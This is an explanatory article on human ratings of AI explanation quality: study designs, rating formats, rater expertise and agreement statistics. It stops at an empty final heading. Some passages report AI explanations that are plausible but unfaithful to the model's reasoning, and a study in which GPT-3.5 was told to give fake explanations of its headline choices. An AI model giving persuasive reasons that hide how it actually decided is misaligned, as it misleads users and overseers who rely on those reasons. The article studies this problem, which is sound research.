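# Human ratings of explanation quality: how the studies are designed, how reliable they are, and how persuasive text wins high scores

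## What does a person judge when rating an explanation?

People rate explanations by scoring them, usually on a numbered scale or with a yes or no. An explanation here is a text offered as the reason for something, such as a fact about the world or an answer from a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. Psychologists collect these ratings to learn what people look for when they ask why something happened. Researchers who work on language models collect them because the models can give a fluent reason for almost any answer, and developers want to know whether the reasons are any good.

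Papers often report these ratings as a single average. The meaning of that average depends on what raters had in mind when they scored, which may differ from what the researcher meant to ask.

### The parts of a rating study

In a rating study, a person called the rater reads an item and at least one explanation of it, then answers a question about them on a scale the researchers fixed beforehand. An item is one thing that needs explaining, such as a question with its answer.

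Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, asked 412 people recruited online to rate explanations involving 16 made-up living things and artifacts. One was the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface during the day. Each rater saw one of four explanations for why it rises: light-seeking receptors control its motion, it replenishes oxygen at the surface, it is a glenta and glentas do this, or, circularly, some things can rise to the ocean's surface. Raters were first trained to judge how good an explanation was rather than whether it was true, and then scored it from 1 ("very bad explanation") to 9 ("very good explanation").

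*WT5?!* (2020) describes a language model that researchers trained to explain its own predictions. Raters saw the model's input, predicted label, and explanation, and answered whether the explanation supported the label. Five people rated each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation counted as correct if most of them approved. If a rater failed an attention check, the researchers threw out that batch of ten examples and had it rated again.

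The glenta raters scored explanations of a fact about the world. In *WT5?!* the explanation accompanied a model's answer, which makes the word "why" ambiguous. It can refer to why a film review is negative, which depends on what the reviewer wrote, or to why the model labelled it negative, which depends on what happened inside the model. The two may have little to do with each other. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) restates an older distinction between introspective systems, whose explanations describe how the model reached its decision, and justification systems, which output evidence for the decision. A rater who reads "Because the reviewer found the plot tedious" can't tell from the sentence which kind of system produced it.

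### Four qualities that can come apart

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Accuracy is whether the explanation's claims about the world are true and support a correct answer. Faithfulness, which applies only when explaining a model's answer, is whether the explanation reflects what led the model to that answer. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps someone with a task, such as deciding whether to rely on the answer or finding a fault in the system.

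These distinctions roughly follow current usage. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (her word for usefulness) as separate dimensions that need separate tests. Accuracy is the quality people most easily confuse with faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against this confusion because a sound argument for the right answer may bear no relation to how the model got there.

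An invented case shows how much the four can differ. A bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who has held the same job for nine years and already spends 52 percent of her income on debt. The refusal is correct, because people with that much debt often fail to repay. But her debts had no effect on the model's output. The model refused her because of her postcode, even though people in her district repay as well as anyone else. Here are three explanations the bank might send her.

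| Explanation | Plausible? | Accurate? | Faithful? | Useful to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are too high for your income." | Yes | Yes | No | The applicant, in judging what she can afford |
| "You have changed jobs too often." | Yes, to anyone without her file | No | No | Nobody |
| "You live in the wrong district." | To few people | No, since the district does not predict repayment | Yes | An auditor who is looking for discrimination |

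A rater who sees only the refusal and the text would probably score the first two well and the third badly, even though only the third would lead an auditor to the fault. Usefulness also depends on the reader. The sentence about debts helps the applicant with her budget but misleads the auditor.

### Where the distinction comes from

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), a short position paper, was an early warning about this in machine learning. It distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. Even simplifying an explanation for the user counts as persuasion in this sense, so the term doesn't imply wrongdoing.

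She worried about researchers choosing between explanation methods by testing them on people. Users understand and trust a model better when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then beyond some point an explanation scores higher for resembling the user's mistake. Publication makes this worse because other researchers build on the top-scoring methods, and nobody may ever notice that the scores came from agreeing with users' assumptions.

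Herman proposed two remedies. One is to work in two steps, first building the most faithful explanation that the format permits and only then simplifying it. A decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) might come out 40 levels deep and then lose everything below the tenth. Researchers can check the first step against the model by calculation, with no raters at all. Her other remedy puts the user's expectations into the mathematics openly, as a term in the quantity that the explanation method tries to minimise:

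$$C_{user}\sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

For each case $x_i$, the term grows with the gap between the answer the user expects and the answer the explanation implies. The weight $C_{user}$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. At 0, the user's expectations have no effect. The scheme's advantage is that someone has to choose this number. Herman conceded that measuring what users know is expensive and never complete, and the paper reports no experiment with either remedy.

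The now standard vocabulary comes mostly from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They defined plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning, and they criticized many papers for conflating the two or not saying which one they were testing. Their first example was a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to sound like a person explaining, but nothing in the training ties its output to the model's decision. To show the harm this can do, they described a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

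Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation matched it, they would not need the explanation. Users' success at a task doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that is supposed to highlight the input words that drove the model's answer. Instead, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight misdescribes the model.

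The pair went further in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). An interpretation is plausible, on the definition there, if it convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct or the interpretation faithful. Since a developer who pursues that quality is pursuing persuasion for its own sake, the paper calls the pursuit an ethical issue. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) supplies a reason why readers are exposed to it: people assume that an explanation reflects how the decision came about, as they would with a human explainer, and they carry the assumption over to machines. (XAI is short for explainable AI, the field's usual name.)

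### What an open question leaves to the rater

When raters are asked only "how good is this explanation?", they have to decide what "good" means, and some of the four qualities are easier to judge than others. Raters can't see whether an explanation is faithful. To judge accuracy, they need knowledge of the subject or time to look things up. They can judge usefulness only when somebody tries to use the explanation. Plausibility is the easiest to judge, because they need only notice whether the text convinced them. This is a good reason to expect plausibility to dominate the ratings, as Jacovi and Goldberg held.

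In the second half of the glenta experiment, however, ratings depended partly on what raters expected to need next. Vasilyeva and colleagues asked some raters to guess, after each rating, whether a new organism or object had the same property. One group guessed from information about causes and another from information about functions. In the causes group, explanations by mechanism (the receptors) averaged 7.44 and explanations by purpose (the oxygen) 6.57. In the functions group the order flipped, to 6.64 and 7.49. All the raters had the same descriptions and explanations, so their ratings of "goodness" included some judgement of usefulness. The shift was modest compared with the gap between real explanations and circular ones, which averaged 1.88, but it is about as large as the differences that decide many comparisons between methods.

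Researchers can narrow the choice of what to judge by asking raters several questions. Sun lists the qualities usually rated in free-text explanations: fluency, clarity, coherence, informativeness, factual correctness, redundancy and helpfulness. *ACORN* (2024) has raters score, among other things, whether an explanation is well written and relevant, how much unnecessary information it contains, and whether it contrasts the correct answer with the predicted one.

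Asking about specific qualities works better for some than for others. A rater who knows the subject can judge whether an explanation is factually correct. A rating of helpfulness is a prediction, because nobody has yet used the explanation for anything. *ACORN* also includes criteria meant to capture unfaithfulness. A rater may notice that an explanation argues for a different answer from the one the model gave, and can reasonably be suspicious of it. The dangerous case is a smooth explanation that fits the answer but played no part in producing it, which raters can't detect from the text however the question is worded. *ACORN* adds an overall score for anything else raters consider, which again leaves them to decide what to judge.

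### Why researchers still ask people, and how seldom

Human ratings have these problems, but the obvious way to score explanations by computer, comparing each one with an explanation a person wrote, also works poorly because a free-text explanation seldom has only one correct version. In one item from *e-ViL* (2021), a model must say whether a picture fits the sentence "The people are flying kites at the beach". The human-written explanation for the answer "contradiction" is "construction site is different from the beach". "These workers are nowhere near the sea" would be just as good but shares almost no words with it.

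The same paper measured the problem on 3,566 explanations that people had rated. On one dataset, which requires complex and often speculative explanations of images, several standard measures of word overlap had no statistically significant correlation with the human scores. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) concludes that the free form of such explanations makes human evaluation "almost necessary". It also notes doubts about the human-written explanations, which often omit part of what a reader would need to reach the answer.

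Explanations with a more rigid form fare little better. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "with a smaller debt you would have got the loan". *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic measures with human ratings. Across all the explanations, only one measure tracked human ratings of overall quality, with a correlation of 0.31, while the others stayed below 0.1. Combining the measures gave no reliable substitute for raters either. These results are a good reason not to use the measures to predict human ratings, but they don't show that the ratings were right, since a measure of something other than plausibility could work correctly and still differ from them.

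Human ratings look hard to replace, yet most papers on explainability include no test with people. The most quoted figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, including 253 whose title or abstract suggested a test with people. They read those 253 and found that 128 had run one, or 0.7 percent of the total.

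The 0.7 percent figure is almost certainly too low, because the search left out workshop papers, and papers that ran a user study without mentioning it in the abstract never reached the reading stage. Suh and colleagues remark that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7 percent. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 11 percent of the papers claimed a user study, while 56 percent claimed a test of faithfulness. In a smaller check on two 2025 conferences, one on language and one on computer vision, about a fifth of papers had user studies. These figures are rough too, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 percent of 25 spot checks, but a tenth to a fifth is a more believable estimate for the main conferences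 than 0.7 percent.

Researchers measure plausibility more often than they run user studies, because they can estimate it without one. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 in which 68 of the 181 with quantitative tests used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The easy way to estimate it is to have people mark the important words or image regions once, then compute how far each method's highlights overlap with those marks.

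When researchers did test on people, the tests were often weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked people to choose between the new method and a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors, or only asked them to say yes or no to whether the method was explainable.

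## Which design choices change the scores?

An explanation can score well merely because raters compared it with something worse. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with explanations that people had written for three published datasets. Which ones raters preferred depended on the dataset. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its percentages don't describe current models, but the study is still useful because the researchers collected ratings of the same texts in several different ways.

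### Which rival the raters see

Raters read a question, its correct answer and two explanations, one by GPT-3 and one by a person, and picked the explanation that better justified the answer. The study used 250 items from each of three datasets, with three raters per item. Two of the datasets, CoS-E and ECQA, explain answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The third, e-SNLI, explains why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

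The choice of human-written explanations for comparison can determine whether GPT-3 appears to explain better or worse than people. Against explanations from CoS-E, GPT-3 won 44.8 percent of the judgements and lost 20.3 percent, and the rest were ties. Against those from ECQA, it won only 34.4 percent and lost 52.7 percent. Many CoS-E explanations are barely sentences. For example, to explain why the result of applying for a job is being employed, one worker wrote "being employed applying for job".

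GPT-3's own explanations also differed between these two comparisons, which makes the results harder to interpret. The model learned the task from examples in its prompt (the text it receives as input), and those examples came from whichever dataset it was being compared with. The researchers then wrote 115 better explanations and used those as examples instead. Raters who saw GPT-3's old and new explanations side by side preferred the new ones by 79.6 percent to 6.9 where the old examples came from CoS-E, and by 74.7 to 15.9 where they came from ECQA. When raters compared the same new explanations with the human-written ones, the result still depended on the dataset, with GPT-3 beating CoS-E by a wide margin but only tying with ECQA.

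| Human-written rival | GPT-3 with the rival dataset's examples | GPT-3 with the researchers' examples | Researchers' examples, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 to 20.3 | 78.9 to 7.2 | 93.5 to 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 to 52.7 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 70.1 to 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 to 63.6 | 40.7 to 49.6 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

Each cell gives the percentage of judgements favouring GPT-3, then the percentage favouring the human-written text. For the last column, GPT-3 wrote five explanations per item, and a second model, trained on raters' yes-or-no verdicts, picked the one that raters seemed most likely to accept. GPT-3 itself is the same throughout the table, but the share of judgements in its favour ranges from a quarter to more than nine tenths.

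An explanation can also win a comparison without being informative. In the job example, GPT-3 wrote that applying "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome". All three raters preferred this to the CoS-E fragment, and two preferred it to the ECQA text, even though the ECQA text mentions the interview that comes between applying and being employed.

### One text at a time, or two side by side

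Wiegreffe and colleagues also showed raters one explanation at a time and asked whether it was acceptable. For the everyday questions, raters accepted about 75 percent of GPT-3's explanations and about 55 percent of ECQA's, although the two had done about equally well in direct comparison. On e-SNLI, the human-written explanations won the direct comparison by only nine points, but raters judging single explanations accepted about 85 percent of them and only half of GPT-3's. Different groups of raters took part, so the format may not account for all of the difference, but a reader who saw only one set of results would misjudge the other.

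*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats directly, using general answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and now outdated assistant model. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same answers. The results differed in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. This figure overstates the conflict between the formats, because it includes pairs with equal scores where the rater preferred one answer on seeing both, and because raters often disagree about pairs in any case.

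In cases the researchers looked at closely, raters scored denser answers higher when rating them one at a time, but chose the more accurate answer when they saw two together, possibly because contradictions between the answers prompted them to check the facts.

The rating format affected which system came out ahead. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that picked the best of several answers, one based on GPT-3.5's scores for single answers and one based on its choices between pairs. When people compared answers in pairs, the system based on paired choices led the original model by 11.2 points, and the system based on single scores led it by 5.3. When people scored answers one at a time, the paired-choice system led by 4 points and the single-score system by 5.

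Another weakness of single scores is that people use numbered scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on aesthetic judgements, one rater's scores averaged 2.30 on a five-point scale and another's averaged 3.65. If different raters score two explanation methods, a gap of that size may have nothing to do with the explanations.

Trust in a model's answer seems to depend on the format too. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. GPT-3.5, also an old model now, wrote headlines for article snippets in several styles. In some it explained its choice, and in others it followed an instruction to give a completely fake explanation, different from its actual reasoning. Participants saw the responses one at a time and rated their agreement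 with the statement "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5.

The average rating was close to 4 for every style, and the differences between styles were not statistically significant (p = 0.60). Clear differences appeared when the same people then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. They ranked the fake explanations below the genuine ones, but above responses that contained no reasons, only a boast of having thought deeply.

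The experiment doesn't show that people can spot an unfaithful explanation once they have something to compare it with. "Genuine" only meant that GPT-3.5 had not been told to lie, and nobody checked whether those explanations reflected what led the model to its headline. Some of the fake explanations also referred to unrelated articles, and participants named irrelevant information as a reason for distrust, so they may just have noticed that the text was irrelevant.

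Each person saw 11 responses to the same snippet in a row, so the ratings weren't fully isolated, and a non-significant difference in the trust ratings is weak evidence that trust was equal. Still, the ranking showed a preference that the ratings missed, and forcing people to put responses in order can't by itself make them agree on the order. The ranking doesn't show how large the preference is, or whether it would matter to someone who sees one response at a time, as users of these systems usually do.

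With yes-or-no ratings, researchers also have to decide how many raters must say yes. Wiegreffe and colleagues accepted an explanation only if all three raters approved it, and 46.3 percent of GPT-3's explanations of the everyday questions passed. If they had required only two of the three, following the majority rule in *WT5?!*, 77.9 percent would have passed.

### One overall score, or several

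*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) argues for measuring several qualities separately, because a single overall score doesn't show which quality earned it. But raters may answer separate questions from one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people rated explanations from a fake-review detector on six qualities, including satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99 in the researchers' statistical model, so the two questions in effect measured the same thing. The researchers kept the scores separate because the concepts differ, but nothing in the data supports treating them as separate findings.

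*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) shows a similar pattern across 30 scenarios. Ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust rose and fell with overall satisfaction, but complexity ratings did not. Satisfied raters put complexity near the middle of the scale, while dissatisfied raters more often called the explanation too simple or too complex. The wording may be part of the reason, since the best answer to the complexity question was in the middle and a satisfied rater couldn't just give the top score on every scale.

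Wiegreffe and colleagues took more trouble than most to keep the qualities apart. Raters first saw the explanation without its question and said whether it was true and grammatical. Only then did they see the question and answer, and say whether the explanation added new information, whether that information supported the answer, and whether there was enough of it. Raters judged overall acceptability in a separate run. Its correlations with the individual qualities were all weak:

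| Quality | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 |
| Generality (a rater can judge its truth without more information) | 0.25 |
| Support for the answer | 0.22 |
| Truth | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 |
| New information | 0.05 |

Raters' approval was more closely related to grammar than to truth, and had almost no relation to whether the explanation told them anything new. This may be partly because the researchers pooled five sets of explanations. One set, CoS-E, was both the least grammatical and by far the least acceptable, which would produce a link between grammar and approval even if raters paid little attention to grammar within each set.

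The figure for new information has a similar problem. ECQA offered the most new information because its writers explained why the wrong answers were wrong as well as why the right one was right. But the researchers hid the wrong answers from raters, who often complained that ECQA explanations contained too much. The researchers acknowledged that this may have biased the study against ECQA. So 0.05 is probably too low, though the error would have to be very large for the true figure to exceed the one for grammar.

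### What a standard questionnaire measures

Researchers can also use a ready-made questionnaire instead of writing their own questions. One is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. People who have used a system and read its explanations mark from 1 to 5 how far they agree with eight statements. They agree or disagree that, from the explanation, they understand how the tool works, and that the explanation:

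- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the tool
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the tool is
- lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to

The scale is still in use. Participants in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) filled in a lightly reworded version.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and the eight statements measure that feeling. None of them concerns whether the explanation is true, and someone who has completely misunderstood the tool could agree with them all. Hoffman and colleagues therefore treat users' actual understanding as something to test separately. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) also distinguishes satisfaction from comprehension.

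The scale once had a ninth statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many people who reviewed the draft found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreement lowered the explanation's score. Without it, a person who tends to agree with any statement will give every explanation a high score.

To check that the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate both kinds, on subjects such as how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. The good explanations scored higher, though the difference was only marginally significant. Each bad explanation was sparse, partly irrelevant and partly incorrect, so the test can't show how raters would score one that was detailed and relevant but wrong.

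### Whether the explained answer is correct

Every item in Wiegreffe and colleagues' comparisons came with the correct answer. When the researchers tried the task themselves in pilot studies, they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly if they disagreed with the answer it supported. They therefore gave GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, even where it would have produced a different one. Since some questions had more than one defensible answer, they also hid the alternatives from raters and told them to pretend that the given answer was right.

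Other studies, such as *e-ViL*, had dealt with the problem by discarding every item that the model got wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues objected that this may make the explanations look better than they are, because only the items the model could handle remain. In both designs, raters see only explanations of correct answers, and the pilots suggest that this raises the scores. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave no figure for how much their own disagreement had lowered the scores.

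Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the answers to explain. When it had to answer the everyday questions itself, it got only 50.8 percent right. Raters accepted its explanations about equally often whether or not it would have answered correctly. GPT-3 could therefore write acceptable explanations for answers it would not have given, and the researchers took this as a reason not to use its explanations in practice.

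When raters are told to assume an answer is correct, their ratings can show which text better explains an answer already known to be right, but not how a reader would react to an explanation of a wrong one. People who use a model in practice see both right and wrong answers, and nobody tells them to assume the answers are right.

### Who does the rating

Most studies hire crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay, and they may rate more generously than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average scores than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of supportive messages. The researchers suggest that untrained raters credit the writer's good intentions. Such intentions are less apparent in a dry explanation of a tax rule, so the effect may be smaller for explanations.

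Experts also seem to notice differences that crowd workers miss. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with stories by people and by GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards. English teachers clearly preferred the human stories, but crowd workers who rated the two kinds separately showed no preference for them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that crowd workers find it especially hard to judge usefulness and redundancy, which both matter a good deal in an explanation.

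Newer work on summaries suggests that crowd workers share a standard that differs from the experts'. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared crowd and expert ratings of the same summaries. The crowd's overall scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.068), although crowd workers' scores predicted one another's fairly well. A halo effect doesn't explain the gap, because if crowd workers had been rating only general quality, their overall scores should have resembled the experts'. Their scores on the four qualities did move together somewhat more than the experts' did, and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) goes further, concluding that the crowd did not separate the qualities at all.

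Whether the choice of raters changes a study's conclusion depends on what the researchers want to know. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 comparisons of general model responses in which the crowd workers agreed among themselves and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent of them, but their average results ranked the six models in the same order. That match was partly luck, because two of the models were so close that they had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, Jha calculates an 86 percent chance that at least one would move. A study that compares a few very different explanation methods would therefore probably reach the same conclusion with different raters, but one that uses each explanation's score, for instance to train a model, is more likely to be affected.

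None of these comparisons used explanations, so they indicate the likely direction of the effect but little about its size. Experts are also not always the right people to ask. Usefulness depends on the reader, so Schuff and colleagues argue that any rating of quality holds only for a particular group of readers.

### Training, time and pay

Training may not be enough to get expert ratings from ordinary people. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested this on a related task, telling human writing from GPT-3's in stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained raters were right 49.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. In a sample of their comments, they mentioned form (spelling, grammar, style) nearly twice as often as content.

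The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on new raters. One group read instructions to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Another practised on three texts and saw the correct answers with reasons. A third practised on pairs of human and machine texts. Only practice on single texts improved accuracy significantly, and only to 55 percent. Training with examples got raters to pay more attention to content. This suggests that examples might help raters look past an explanation's style, although the extra attention did little for accuracy here.

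These GPT-3 results are now dated, and spotting machine writing is a different task from judging an explanation. Still, they suggest that a few minutes of training won't make crowd workers rate text the way English teachers do. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead screened raters with a paid qualifying exam, graded against the researchers' own answers. The median score on the first run was 11 out of 18, which they made the pass mark. The exam probably removed careless raters, but it also selected people who already judged explanations much as the researchers did.

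How time and pay affect the scores is mostly guesswork, because none of these studies varied either one by itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour, and the raters took about 30 seconds to read an item, compare two explanations and choose, which is long enough to notice a clumsy sentence but rarely long enough to look up a fact. Sharma and colleagues gave each participant a $5 gift card for about half an hour of work, which included 66 agree-or-disagree questions as well as the rankings. That workload could have flattened the ratings. Clark and colleagues suspect that small batches of work that reward speed push raters to focus on fluency, which they can judge without reading closely.

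Researchers also decide whose work to keep. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 participants (18.6 percent) for reasons such as copied or uninterpretable comments. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the ratings of anyone who worked implausibly fast, and of anyone whose removal substantially improved agreement among the rest. Excluding hurried raters does little harm, but the agreement rule could also have excluded a careful rater who kept rejecting explanations that the others liked.

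## How reliable are the ratings?

Raters often give the same explanation different scores. This matters most when researchers use the scores to judge individual explanations, for instance to throw out the bad ones, because another rater might have reversed the decision. It matters less when they only want to compare two methods, because they can average hundreds of scores, and much of the disagreement cancels out.

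Agreement is how closely different raters score the same explanation, while reliability is how consistent a study's scores would be with new raters or on another occasion. A study can have poor agreement but highly reliable averages, so readers can't infer one from the other. *Evaluation of Text Generation*, a 2020 survey, notes that many papers on machine-written text report no agreement figure, and that the reported figures are usually below the acceptable range on most scales.

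### How alpha works

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of explanations that get the same score from both raters. But two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree half the time. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance. One common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on methods for analysing the content of texts. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out, its general form is

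$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same explanation. $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if the same scores were shuffled at random among the explanations. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when their agreement is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

In this invented example, two raters use a five-point scale to score one set of four explanations that vary a lot in quality and another set that are all fairly good. The squared difference between the raters' scores measures their disagreement.

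| Explanation | Varied set, rater 1 | Varied set, rater 2 | Good set, rater 1 | Good set, rater 2 | Squared difference (same in both sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The observed disagreement in both sets is 1.5, the average of the last column. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 28 pairs that the eight scores in a set can form, which is 4.57 for the varied set and 1.14 for the good set. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5/4.57 = 0.67 for the varied set and 1 − 1.5/1.14 = −0.31 for the good set.

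The raters disagreed by the same amount in both sets. Alpha fell because the good explanations were so similar in quality that the raters' small disagreements were as large as the differences between the explanations. Alpha therefore depends on the explanations as well as the raters, and researchers can raise it just by adding a few very bad explanations to the study.

### When nearly every explanation passes

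The problem gets worse with yes-or-no ratings. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 explanations are acceptable. Both approve 96, and each rejects 2 that the other approves, so their raw agreement is 96 percent.

Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two raters agreed on 96 percent of the explanations, and each approved 98 percent. By chance, they would both approve 0.98 × 0.98 of the explanations and both reject 0.02 × 0.02, for a total agreement of 0.9608. This is slightly more than the 0.96 observed, so kappa is about −0.02, and someone who saw only that figure would think the raters had been guessing.

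The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient that avoids this result by calculating chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, chance agreement is $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of approvals. Here $p_e$ is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04, and the coefficient is 0.96.

Both numbers are correct but incomplete. The raters almost always gave the same answer, as Gwet's coefficient indicates, but they never rejected the same explanation, so the data provide no evidence that they would agree in recognising a bad one. Researchers can address this by reporting the raw counts and including explanations that ought to fail. This matters for studies that discard every item the model got wrong, because nearly all raters are likely to approve the explanations that remain.

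### How far raters of explanations agree

Agreement between raters of explanations ranges from almost none to very good. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, found both extremes in one project. Raters scored 300 human-written explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and for clarity. A third of the explanations were about logical relations between sentences, a third about false political claims, and a third about posts that imply hatred.

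The researchers started with crowd workers who lived in the United States, had completed at least 5,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 98 percent, but alpha was only 0.139. They abandoned those ratings and turned to graduate students, who trained on examples of low, moderate and high quality and then had to match the answer key on at least nine of ten test questions. Seven of the eight candidates passed, one of them on a second attempt. With three of these raters per explanation, alpha was 0.721.

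Training may have caused much of the improvement, but the groups also differed in other ways. The students were paid by the hour and took about two minutes per explanation. The test also removed a candidate whose scores didn't fit the key, so some of the gain in agreement comes from choosing people who share the researchers' standard, as with Wiegreffe and colleagues' qualifying exam.

Crowd workers sometimes agree more closely than this. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) reports kappas from 0.72 to 0.81 on five datasets, with two crowd workers rating each explanation. The researchers first checked that these raters could solve the task themselves, kept only explanations of correct answers, and asked only whether the explanation justified the answer. That question is fairly concrete and leaves much less to the rater's judgment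 than asking how clear an explanation is on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reliability varies with the question raters are asked, even within a single study. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), the same 20 expert raters scored the same 30 illustrated explanations of school problems on seven criteria. Alpha was at least 0.80 for logical coherence and for whether the diagram matched the problem, about 0.65 for teaching effectiveness, and only about 0.30 for visual consistency and layout. Experts can point to a missing step in an argument but have no similar test for whether a layout is pleasing.

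Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) covers experienced forecasters who rated the written reasons behind one another's predictions. Among 850 pairs of raters who had each scored at least 100 of the same texts, the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation 0.33. Merging the scale's five points into three lowered kappa to 0.20 and the correlation to 0.26, and merging them into two lowered the figures to 0.12 and 0.15, because merging discarded information about which texts each rater liked more. The forecasters gave the same answer 68.6 percent of the time on the two-point scale, but much of that agreement was due to chance.

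### ChatGPT as a rater, on coarse and fine scales

Huang and colleagues also had ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version from May 2023) rate the same 300 explanations three times each, and averaged the results. The correlation between these averages and the trained raters' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and the quality being rated.

Huang and colleagues then checked how often ChatGPT put an explanation in the same category as the raters, using the F1 score, a measure of classification success that runs from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's best score was 1.00 with two categories (low and high), 0.90 with three, and 0.58 with all seven points of the scale. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT matches people well only on coarse scales.

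That conclusion also needs a correction for chance. Most explanations fell into the "high" category, so a program that always answered "high" would do well on the two-category test. For explanations of implied hatred, ChatGPT scored 0.01 higher than such a program on informativeness and 0.01 lower on clarity. On the seven-point scale, its F1 scores for the same explanations were much lower, but it beat a program that always gave the most common score by 0.30 on informativeness and 0.23 on clarity. For this dataset, the lower scores on the seven-point scale are therefore better evidence of judgement than the near-perfect scores on the two-category test, which are hardly evidence of it. On the logical relations, ChatGPT clearly beat the constant answer on every scale.

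### What averaging can and cannot fix

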